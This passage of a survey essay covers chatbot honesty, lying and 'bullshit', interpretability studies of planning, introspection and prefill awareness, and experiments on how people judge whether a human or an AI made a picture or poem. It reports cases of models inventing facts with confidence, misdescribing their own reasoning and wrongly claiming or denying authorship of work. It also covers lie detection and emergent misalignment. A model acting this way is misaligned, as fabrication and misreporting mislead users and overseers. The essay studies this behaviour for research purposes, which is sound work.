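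The philosopher Dale Miller replied to Schwitzgebel that a paper's appearance in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that the author hardly matters. Another commenter answered that published papers vary widely, and that authors have usually thought about their topic far longer than the referees have. Miller agreed that a paper by a respected philosopher is worth more attention, but doubted that this holds for a paper by an unknown human.

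The best reply to both Schwitzgebel and TsviBT is that people can believe a source with a good enough record, as they believe a clock, even if nobody is telling them anything. Almotahari suggests that language models might be like clocks, and cites the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells people things, and an indicator, from which people can learn things. Another commenter on Daily Nous, Matthew Braham, asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. Readers don't need to trust the author of a proof that others have checked.

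The reply covers claims that people can check, and claims from a source whose record they have checked in similar cases. It doesn't cover what the father said at a wedding if only his friend heard him. The woman then has no record to consult except the friend's own, and has to take his word. A chatbot's good record on other subjects doesn't help. If the friend typed his memory into the chatbot and asked for help with the wording, the woman can still rely on the chain of information, but the friend is the one telling her.

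Part of trusting an author is assuming that a text makes sense, before asking whether it is true. A commenter on Daily Nous who posts as "Meme" had given half-written papers to Claude and found some of its reasoning hard to follow. Meme would have assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth the effort, but had no such confidence in Claude's. Another commenter described the same experience. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that readers lose a reason to work at a text when they can't presume that someone had a thought to express.

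### Lying, bullshit and deception without a deceiver

On the usual definition, people lie when they say something they believe to be false and intend someone else to believe it. So the friend in case A lies if he thinks that the father was ashamed of his daughter, even if his motive is kind. In case B, he lies if he tells the chatbot to say that the father was proud, knowing that he wasn't. Using a chatbot makes no more difference here than using a printed card would. If the chatbot adds that the father was proud unprompted, and the friend leaves it in without caring whether it is true, he isn't lying, because a liar must have some view of the truth in order to hide it. He is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter, who pays no attention to the truth.

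Lying is usually defined as requiring a belief and an intention, so a chatbot with neither can't lie, however many falsehoods it produces. Deception can also be defined without intent, as any behaviour that systematically induces false beliefs. Harmless hoverflies deceive birds in this sense without intending to, because their stripes make them look like wasps.

Frankfurt's concept of bullshit seems to offer a middle position, because it requires neither a belief about the truth nor a wish to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied it to chatbots in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, and several other writers had made the connection since 2022. But Frankfurt was describing people, who could have cared about the truth and didn't. It would be odd to criticise a pair of dice for being indifferent to the truth.

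In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) tries to solve this by locating the indifference in how developers train models. Raters tend to prefer outputs that sound complete and confident, and they mark down refusals and admissions of uncertainty, so training rewards the model for giving a good impression. DeVilling calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter" and argues that, despite the paper's title, it involves no intention to deceive.

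In one example from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it agreed and apologised. In another, a user asked a coding assistant to use "the hypothetical library 'FastJSON'", and it supplied plausible code. DeVilling treats this as a fabrication, but the example is less convincing because the user had called the library hypothetical and the assistant may have been playing along. Its added claim that the library was much faster than the standard one is harder to excuse.

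DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth plays no part in the rewards. Raters sometimes notice errors, and developers reward models for code that passes tests and answers that match known solutions. A model's indifference to truth therefore probably varies with how easily someone can check its output. It should be weakest in programming and strongest in cases like the condolence note, where raters can judge whether the sentence is comforting but don't know whether a stranger's father was proud.

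DeVilling also considers a model that is honest in a statistical sense. On 50 trivia questions, its internal confidence is 70 percent and it gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it gives every answer as a flat "The answer is X." A user who believes every answer will be wrong 15 times without warning. DeVilling writes that here "the language deceives". This uses the definition of deception based on effects, although the paper's main thesis, that the pattern isn't deception, uses the one based on intent.

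The definition based on effects may include too much. An old map systematically gives people false beliefs about a road that has moved, but it is merely out of date. The hoverfly seems to differ from the map because the birds' mistake helps to explain why its stripes exist, since flies that fooled birds survived. The corresponding question about a chatbot is whether its training rewarded misleading outputs because they misled people. If raters preferred unhedged answers because they mistook them for knowledge, users' false beliefs are part of the explanation, as the birds' mistake is. If the model learned a mistake from an outdated website, it is more like the map.

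The two definitions are useful for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know how often it misleads people, and its intentions matter only so far as they help predict this. Someone who feels betrayed wants to know whether anybody meant to mislead her. For the woman in case C, that might be someone at the company. If its staff discovered that their training method rewarded comforting inventions, and kept using it because users liked them, they would have knowingly let her be misled, whether or not the chatbot can intend anything.

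### The honesty that developers ask for

Developers have had to decide what honesty means for a model before philosophers have agreed. OpenAI organised the October 2026 version of its rules, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

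This wording is close to the belief-based definition of lying, because it compares what the model outputs with what it knows. But it doesn't mention an intention to deceive. The Tokyo answer breaks the rule because the model had no way of knowing the time. The flat trivia answers also break it, because they hide the model's uncertainty. A falsehood that the model learned from a bad source and treats as certain doesn't break it. Taken by itself, the wording also allows true statements that mislead. Suppose the woman asks whether her father was proud of her, and the chatbot answers that fathers often find it hard to show how proud they are. That may be true, but it may also lead her to believe that her father was proud of her, which the chatbot had no grounds to suggest. A rule based on effects would cover this case more clearly.

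Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A system can follow a rule about matching its outputs to its information without having any intentions, just as a scale can be accurate without them. Honesty as a virtue is more demanding because, in people, it includes an unwillingness to deceive even when deceiving would be easy and welcome. Requiring it of a model makes most sense if the model can have something like an intention to deceive and refrain from acting on it. Requiring an honest character therefore tends to favour the definition of lying that depends on intent.

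Any rule of either kind has to distinguish sincere statements from performed ones, or it would forbid fiction. A chatbot that writes a swindler's letter for a novel hasn't lied to the novelist, just as Ridge's actor is merely non-sincere on stage. The performance is harmless because both sides know it is one. Suppose the bereaved woman asks the chatbot to write as her father, and it produces "I was always proud of you." At first she knows that this is a performance, but after an hour she may have begun to treat the same kind of sentence as information about him. A rule based only on the chatbot's side of the conversation would not account for this change.

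OpenAI's wording also creates a practical problem. To find out whether a model is truthful about what it knows, developers need evidence of its knowledge other than its own statements. Researchers have begun to look for such evidence inside the networks.

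## Tests on language models for beliefs and plans behind their words

Philosophers who disagree about what a chatbot's sentences mean often agree that the model behind them intends nothing. Vlaad assumes this, and Stone and Stojnić designed their account of meaning to work without intentions. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) write in *Creativity Reconsidered* that AI systems seem unable to represent or desire their outputs, even roughly, before producing them. Experiments can partly check this claim. Researchers can look inside a network for a representation of words it has not yet produced, change that representation, and see whether the output changes. Desires are harder to test for, because people disagree about what would count as one.

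### Two standards for having an intention

By a functional standard, a state counts as an intention if it exists before the output, selects it, and guides the steps that lead to it. A cook who decides to make leek soup buys leeks, and if someone talked her into baking bread instead, she would buy flour. Researchers apply this standard to a model by looking for a state that plays the same role as her decision.

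The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard for beliefs and goals that doesn't require looking inside a system. In his view, a system has them if people can reliably predict its behavior by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program does this when she expects it to defend its queen. The stance works fairly well in case C. Anyone who supposes that the chatbot believes the father is dead and wants to comfort his daughter will correctly expect it not to suggest phoning him.

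Pearson and colleagues discuss critics who think people are projecting when they talk about AI this way. Dennett's standard is easy to meet, since he was willing to credit even a thermostat with very simple beliefs. The two standards can also give opposite answers. For example, a machine that looked up a stored reply to every possible message might be as predictable as a kind friend but contain nothing that functions as an intention to console.

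Neither standard requires feeling, but theorists of creativity usually also require that an agent consciously represent and desire its goals. Experiments on language models record only internal activity and behaviour, so a model could pass them all and still leave open whether it experiences anything.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

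A single neuron in a network usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which each respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". They also injected the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, the model had followed a line about the moon's gentle light with one about a "peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

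In these poems, an early state determined the last word and shaped the words before it, so it meets the functional standard. But the researchers found such states in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed them in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also warn that their tracing gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

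Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, based a definition of planning on the rabbit example. A model plans if it represents a later word, and that representation causes both the later word and the preceding words that prepare for it. Detecting a later word in a model's activity is therefore not enough to show planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would probably produce "is" next anyway.

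Researchers tested whether Qwen-3, a family of open models, plans ahead, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the internal features that represent "accountant" made the successful models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying these features helped the models that had failed. On couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but seldom planned far ahead.

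Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the rabbit effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. In one test, Jacopin injected a rhyme word there and let the model write the whole line. The model used the word as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin then replaced the network's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. This second test resembles the strict test in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which counts a position as a planning site only if swapping the state there substantially redirects the rhyme.

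By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of rhyme planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and steering the network's activity could change the rhyme. The studies intervened in different ways, which may explain part of the conflict. Jacopin sees the negative result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models in that study. Jacopin also notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole original experiment. If planning increases with size, as Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest, the leading models of late 2026 probably plan more than a small model from 2024 did.

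The evidence therefore counts against the claim that models never represent their outputs in advance, but it does much less to show that models mean anything by those outputs. A plan to end on "rabbit" is about a word, and a crossword setter can make such a plan without wanting to tell anyone about rabbits. If researchers found that a chatbot had settled on "proud" before it produced "Your father was", that would explain how the sentence was built, but it wouldn't show whether the system was trying to get the bereaved woman to believe it.

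### Words put in a model's mouth

People can usually tell whether they meant a word. The doctor who texted the nurse by mistake could say at once that the message was for the child. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first put online in 2025, tested whether Claude models can do something similar.

Lindsey used prefilling, in which someone other than the model writes all or part of its reply. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the answer. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model typically said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added the activity pattern for "bread" to the network while it was processing the sentence, before the reply. This time the model more often said it had meant the word, and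 it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the "bread" pattern only after the reply did not have the same effect, and Lindsey also tested patterns for random other words to check that the pattern had to match the inserted word. The model's answer about what it had meant therefore depended partly on what the network was representing before the word appeared. This is some evidence of a state that works like an intention and that the model can use afterwards, but it does not show how the model does this. The model may retrieve something like a stored prediction of its reply, or it may partly recalculate how likely "bread" was, using a sentence that Lindsey had altered.

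Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related effect in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Over 50 runs, it chose among far fewer foods than the version without post-training, which suggests that it settles on a topic before its first word. They also let it answer freely and then asked whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Normally it correctly said no. But when they replaced its stored processing of the question with that of "Describe haggis", it wrongly reported a prefill. The swap had this effect at some point in the exchange for all eight kinds of topic they tried. The model seems to compare what it wrote with an earlier state. However, the prompts were simple, and the model is well behind the leading ones.

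Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on a larger scale. They asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. With the most favourable prompting, it identified 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning. It often returned to its usual choice even when it said that the inserted text was its own.

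The same study found that models sometimes rely on superficial cues when judging whether they wrote something. In long coding sessions, some of Opus 4.5's judgements relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful sessions as its own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything in these sessions, including most of its own successful work. A model's statement that it did or didn't write something is therefore weak evidence about who wrote it.

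In the same study's best-known experiment, Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its processing, sometimes did so, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time, with essentially no false alarms. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned this result using open models. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without any injection. The two models that best reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when offered the prompt as an explanation, they failed to distinguish these trials from real injections. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could detect that something was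 wrong without reliably identifying the concept, and tended to make up common, concrete ones.

These results suggest that the models detect something unusual rather than a particular thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is compatible with that reading, since it traces the ability to a distributed anomaly-detection process that arises in post-training. The criticism applies less directly to the "bread" experiment, because general anomaly detection would not explain why the model is more willing to accept the inserted word when a matching pattern is added.

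### Beliefs that models state and beliefs they represent

Since lying usually requires disbelieving what one says, a test for it needs some measure of belief. A model's own account is not a good measure. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Tracing the model's internal computation showed that one pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and the network combined the two. The model had described how people are taught to add, which was not how it had added. But the researchers found no sign that the model had access to its real method, so there is no reason to think it was hiding anything.

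*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection, acknowledges that it is hard to establish in general whether a model believes something, so it stipulates criteria. A model counts as believing a statement if, for example, developers trained it on material that it could predict well only by treating the statement as true. In other cases, the conversation itself determines whether the model counts as believing the statement. The study looks for statements that the model believes to be false, and does not cover misleading truths or the intention to deceive.

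Suppose the bereaved woman had told the chatbot that her father cut her out of his will in disgust. "Your father was proud of you" might then count as a knowing falsehood, because it contradicts what she said. If she had told the chatbot nothing about him, the model would have no belief about his pride under either criterion. A detector built on those criteria would find no lie, even though the model had made the claim up.

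Other researchers have measured belief by asking the model later. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a study in which a model had to keep a secret during a guessing game. The researchers branched off from the game at different turns and asked the model what the secret was. Because its answers drifted over time, they concluded that its belief was changing. According to the critique, the model may not have chosen a secret until someone asked, just as a child who says "I'm thinking of an animal" may not have picked one yet. Asking reveals only which answer the model favours at that moment. Asvin G. and Lindsey have better evidence of an earlier commitment, because they altered the earlier state and the later verdict changed.

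Singh and colleagues raise a further problem with a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which seemed to show that models can inspect their own beliefs. The models had learned, for example, that the capital of France is Paris, and then read a prompt supporting Rome. They had to learn from examples to predict how strongly their own network favoured each answer, and they succeeded. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the initial vectors for names such as "France" and "Rome". It had no access to the conflict inside the network, yet it matched or beat the models. The models could therefore have succeeded by using facts about the names, such as how common they are.

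### What models assume about a speaker

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that something is wrong with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The speaker implies a belief that it is raining by asserting it, then denies having that belief. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this puzzle, known as Moore's paradox, in *Assertion and Belief* to find out what language models assume about the person behind an assertion.

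Researchers turned 200 statements into sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and told 12 models that someone called Robin had sincerely said them. Eleven of the models were open, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Asked whether Robin made sense, models overall accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a school worksheet and added the comment herself, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 40 without it. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Most of the models thus responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence, not just to its wording.

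Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about Robin. They used a standard mathematical account of conversation, which they explain with four situations:

| Robin | Is the gate closed? | Her evidence | Her belief | Can she sensibly say the sentence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | Yes | It is closed | It is closed | No |
| Ignorant | Yes | None | None | No |
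| Unconvinced | Yes | It is closed | It is open | Yes |
| Reading aloud | No | It is open | It is open | Yes |

The unconvinced Robin resembles someone who has seen the safety reports for a glass walkway but still expects it to break. The account lets her say the sentence if people may assert what their evidence supports. If people may assert only what they believe, she can't. A speaker chooses among the permitted sentences, preferring those that are true in fewer situations because they tell the listener more. The listener then works backwards:

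Speaker(sentence | situation) ∝ permitted(sentence, situation) × 1 / (number of situations where the sentence is true)

Listener(situation | sentence) ∝ prior(situation) × Speaker(sentence | situation)

For instance, when Robin reads aloud, she may say either the plain sentence, which is true in three situations, or Moore's sentence, which is true in two. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the plain sentence with probability 0.4 and Moore's with probability 0.6.

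Zheng and colleagues asked each model, over 12 situations, how likely Robin was to say each sentence and, separately, which situation she was probably in when she said it. When predicting what Robin would say, most models had her assert only what she believes. They predicted that the unconvinced Robin would say the walkway is unsafe, against her evidence, and would not utter Moore's sentence. When interpreting what Robin said, many of the same models took Moore's sentence to come from the unconvinced Robin. With reasoning switched on, they accepted it in 27 to 58 percent of the situations where they had predicted she would not say it, depending on the model family. Haiku and the Qwen models seem to have done this by recalling a rule from philosophy, since their reasoning text named Moore more than 89 percent of the time in some tests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recognize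 this kind of sentence as odd but do not work that out from what assertion requires of the speaker.

This also tests the intentional stance. Someone who thought these models had a settled understanding of assertion would predict that they interpret Robin by the same rule they apply when speaking for her, and that prediction would often be wrong. The questions were all about Robin, so the results do not show whether a model believes its own assertions. Larger models may also be more consistent.

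Models carry some information about the people they are answering. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) had users share the same finished object, such as a birdhouse, after showing that they wanted either to celebrate it or to hear blunt criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's internal activity, to identify which the user wanted. It did so almost perfectly in all six open models, even for phrasings it had not seen. But when users wanted to celebrate, three of the models responded accordingly only 57 to 65 percent of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Adding activity along a related direction raised this to between 85 and 98 percent.

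Such a state is closer to an intention toward a reader than a planned rhyme is, because it is about what another person wants and can guide the reply. A chatbot might choose "proud" because it represents the bereaved woman's wish for reassurance. On Grice's analysis, the chatbot would also have to want her to recognise its intention. Kwon probed for the user's intention, not the model's own, and neither the rhyme studies nor the prefill studies tested for Grice's condition.

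### Intentions that belong to a character

Even a state that met Grice's condition might not be the model's own intention. On the role-play account, which Asvin G. and Lindsey trace to the pseudonymous writer Janus and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, a language model is a simulator with no special attachment to the Assistant or any other character it can produce. A novelist can plan a villain's swindle without intending to swindle anyone. Likewise, if researchers found a plan to console someone inside a network, the plan might belong to the Assistant character rather than to the model.

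Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether post-training changes this relationship. They measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next word, which is close to zero when one word is almost certain. Post-trained models were more certain when continuing their own earlier text than when continuing similar text by another model. Llama without post-training and very small models showed no such gap. Llama was most certain when both writing and reading as the default Assistant, and less certain as a pirate or another character. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character toward being an agent that acts as that character.

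The role-play account can explain much of this. An actor who has played one part for years is surer of those lines than of any others, but is still acting. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a model may be more confident about the Assistant's replies simply because it was trained mostly on them. But their results count against the idea that the Assistant is just one character among many.

Role play also makes belief harder to measure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a probe trained on plain true and false statements to test how a model playing a role responds to claims, including falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. Light methods of inducing the role produced weaker commitment than emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. So a model can state a character's claims without the internal signs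 of treating them as true. The paper cautions that its probe may be tracking how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

The Assistant partly resembles a postulated author, the figure readers imagine to make sense of a work. Neither has a life outside the text, and people credit each with intentions that the words support. But readers infer a postulated author from words already written, so that author can't have caused them. A network's representation of the Assistant is active while the network produces the words, and helps determine them. Developers also shape the Assistant on purpose, and researchers can study its habits.

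The author a reader imagines can differ from the Assistant. The bereaved woman might read "Your father was proud of you" and imagine an author who had known him, but the Assistant is a character who never met him. For a story that a chatbot wrote unaided, the Assistant could provide a link to whatever actually produced the text, which Vlaad's ideal author lacks. Readers who took the Assistant as their postulated author could attribute eleven mentions of rain to its habit of repeating itself, without having to find a purpose for each.

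## Experiments on how readers infer a maker behind pictures and poems

Readers and viewers usually can't inspect the network that may have produced a poem or picture, so they infer a maker from the work and whatever they are told about its origin. Psychologists study this inference with two kinds of experiment.

In a label study, researchers show everyone the same work, tell some people that a human made it and others that an AI did, and compare the ratings. They assign the labels at random, so any reliable difference in ratings must come from the label. But because the label tells people who made the work, these studies can't show what people would conclude for themselves. In a blind study, researchers give no label and ask people to judge the work or guess its maker. This shows which works people take to be human-made. If people also like those works more, though, a blind study can't show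 whether the belief caused the liking or the reverse.

### Favourite pictures and guesses about who made them

In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander invited readers to sort 50 pictures into human-made and AI-made. The 24 human works were highly regarded and ranged from paintings of the 1400s to digital art. Alexander got the other 26 from people who make art with AI image generators, leaving out pictures with obvious defects such as malformed hands. The median score among the 11,123 people who took the test was 60 percent, where guessing would give 50.

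At the end, people named their favourite picture. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged who made it. They called their favourite human-made 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent when everyone else judged the same pictures.

Some people call almost everything human, and some pictures look human to almost everyone. Chen and colleagues allowed for both with a simple model:

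judged human = β × favourite + person's general tendency + picture's general appearance + error

Here "favourite" is 1 if the picture is that person's favourite and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more often people call a picture human-made when they like it best. The estimate was 22.1 percentage points. If half of all people think a picture is human-made, the model predicts that about 72 percent of those who like it best will think so.

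The link was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. It was about the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so it can't come only from people correctly recognising human art. Liking a picture was a poor and slightly misleading sign that a human had made it, since AI pictures made up 55.6 percent of favourites but 52.2 percent of the other pictures that the same people judged. The most popular favourite, *Riverside Cafe*, was AI-made.

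Among the 1,106 people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made favourite, and 80 percent of those believed a human had made it. This group was still the most accurate, with 63.9 percent of answers right. Its members tended to choose AI pictures that other people also took for human work, and they were more likely than fans of AI art to judge the same picture human. They gave their opinions of AI art after the test, so taking it may have affected what they said.

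The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and they were probably more interested in AI than most people. Chen and colleagues couldn't check whether anyone took it twice, and some people may have seen discussions of the answers. These problems limit how well the percentages generalize to the public. They matter less for the comparison between a person's favourite picture and the others that person judged, though the link could be weaker or stronger in other groups. The pictures were also unusual because Alexander chose them to be hard.

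### The same pattern in poems

Porter and Machery published a poetry experiment in 2024 that combined a label study with a blind one. They had 696 people read ten poems, five by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had produced in the styles of other poets. Participants rated each poem on 14 qualities, including how good, moving and meaningful it was. The researchers told one group that named poets had written the poems, and another that an AI program had. They told the remaining 230 people nothing about the authors, and asked them to guess the authorship of each poem after rating it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data.

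People who guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each poem were right 47.3 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They called 61 percent of the AI poems human, but 55 percent of the human ones. They also rated the AI poems higher in quality, at 5.30 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale. With the person and the poem held fixed, each extra point in the rating went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of calling the poem human. This held equally for AI and human poems.

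The two halves of the experiment gave similar figures. People told that poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people told that an AI had. In the group without labels, people rated the poems they took to be human 0.89 points higher than the ones they took to be AI-made. The similar gaps suggest that one process produced both, but they don't show it. The human label also named a known poet, so some of its effect may be due to fame.

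Trained readers may do little better at guessing. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry, criticising its drafts as in a poetry workshop. At their request, the model generated the pen name "Naomi Efron", and a commercial publisher later released a collection under that name. They then gave 50 humanities students and graduates three of its poems and three by established poets. Participants called the human poems human 54 percent of the time and the AI poems 52 percent. With only 300 judgements, the true difference could be as large as 17 points in favour of the human poems. The researchers' criticism had also shaped the model's style, so the AI poems were not free of human intention.

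### Four explanations for the link

Chen and colleagues consider four reasons why people might both like a work and think a human made it. The first is that people who suspect a human painted a picture enjoy it more because of that belief, just as they would if a label had told them so. The link between liking and belief should then be strongest among people hostile to AI art, and it was, at 24.8 points among those with the lowest opinion of it and 16.6 among those with the highest. The order of the questions also allows for this explanation, because people named a favourite only after guessing who had made every picture.

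Chen and colleagues also describe an inference in the opposite direction, which they call "beauty-is-human". People who think that art needs a mind with feelings may treat being moved as evidence of such a mind. This would explain why the link between liking a picture and guessing that a human made it remained, about two thirds as strong, among people who rate AI art highly. It also fits the poetry data, where readers rated the poems before guessing the author, although they may already have suspected who or what wrote a poem when they rated it. Some people stated the inference outright when explaining their guesses about six of the pictures. Explanations that mentioned merit, such as "seems to have artistic vision", went with a guess of "human" 80 percent of the time. But only 1.7 percent of explanations mentioned merit, while 13.9 percent mentioned technical clues such as badly drawn hands.

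A third possibility is that something else about the work leads people both to enjoy it and to credit it to a human. Recognising a famous painting would do this, but the link was just as strong among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. Chen and colleagues can't rule out subtler perceptions that AI pictures also produce, such as a feeling that someone intended the composition.

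The last explanation is that people like to give consistent answers. Someone who has just said that a person wrote a poem may hesitate to call it bad, and someone who has just praised a poem may hesitate to say that a machine wrote it. In an earlier experiment, Chamberlain and colleagues randomly assigned 65 people to rate images first or to guess their origin first, and the order made no difference. That result doesn't rule out this explanation, because a wish to be consistent could affect answers in either order.

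Chen and colleagues suggest a way to test whether people use pleasure as evidence that a human made a picture. Earlier research found that people in a good mood rate their lives as more satisfying, unless someone points out what caused the mood. Researchers could similarly give viewers some pleasure unrelated to a picture and tell some of them where it came from. Pointing out the source should weaken the link between pleasure and belief in a human maker if people use pleasure as evidence, but change little if the belief comes first.

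### Signs of intention in the work itself

People can sometimes see signs of purpose in a picture without being told who made it. In *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues (2025) showed 68 people ten abstract paintings by chimpanzees and ten by adults with no art training. The adults had two minutes for each painting and were told not to depict anything. Viewers identified the painter's species correctly 69 percent of the time. Half the viewers saw versions in which the researchers had evened out colour and texture, so that materials such as oil paint would not reveal which paintings were by apes. In a second study, viewers rated the human paintings as more intentional, balanced and organised, and they preferred the paintings that looked more intentional.

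An older study of metaphor, *Speakers' intentions* (Boswell, 1986), found something similar. It mixed poets' metaphors with randomly generated ones of the same grammatical form. Participants were equally willing to interpret both kinds, but they found the poets' metaphors more meaningful and easier to interpret. People will therefore look for meaning even in randomly generated phrases, though they find it more easily in phrases a person wrote.

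Signs like these distinguish human work from the work of chimpanzees and from random word lists, but they are much less useful for distinguishing it from the output of current AI systems. A system trained on human pictures or poems can reproduce the balance and organisation that people associate with purpose. People who infer a maker from these signs need not be irrational, because until recently almost anything that looked like a finished poem had a poet behind it.

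### What a label changes

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, ran three label studies in which every picture was AI-made. They generated 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, paired each with a human painting, and asked more than 240 people to pick out the AI one. They kept 94 that people couldn't reliably identify. Participants then rated how much they liked the pictures, from 1 to 7, when they were labelled human-created or AI-generated. The gaps in the table were calculated from unrounded figures.

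| What participants did | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compared two pictures with opposite labels (65 people) | 5.29 | 4.87 | 0.42 |
| Saw each picture for half a second while remembering a number | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.11 |
| Looked for at least five seconds and considered the meaning | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.45 |
| Looked for at least five seconds, with no caption | 5.17 | 4.77 | 0.40 |
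| Looked for at least five seconds, with a short caption | 5.41 | 5.29 | 0.12 |

The second and third rows come from one study of 126 students. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly when people try to make sense of a picture, not from their first impression. But the two groups differed in several ways at once, including viewing time, the memory task and the instructions. The instructions may matter most, because they told the slower group to consider the picture's "intended creative meaning", which an AI label makes people doubt.

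In the last study, 127 people rated pictures with or without a caption of about 30 words. One caption described a figure alone in a snowy forest, with greys that "may evoke stillness or longing". GPT-4 wrote the captions, and the researchers edited them to remove any reference to a maker. Each picture had the same caption whether it was labelled AI or human. Captions raised liking by 0.52 points for pictures labelled AI and by 0.24 for those labelled human, but the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

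Wang and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes viewers doubt that there is any intention behind a picture, so they stop trying to make sense of it, and that a caption helps them understand it anyway. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether viewers perceived an intention. A caption might also lead viewers to imagine a thoughtful curator, even if it mentions no one. The study does show that people can come to like a supposedly machine-made picture almost as much as a human-made one without learning anything new about its maker.

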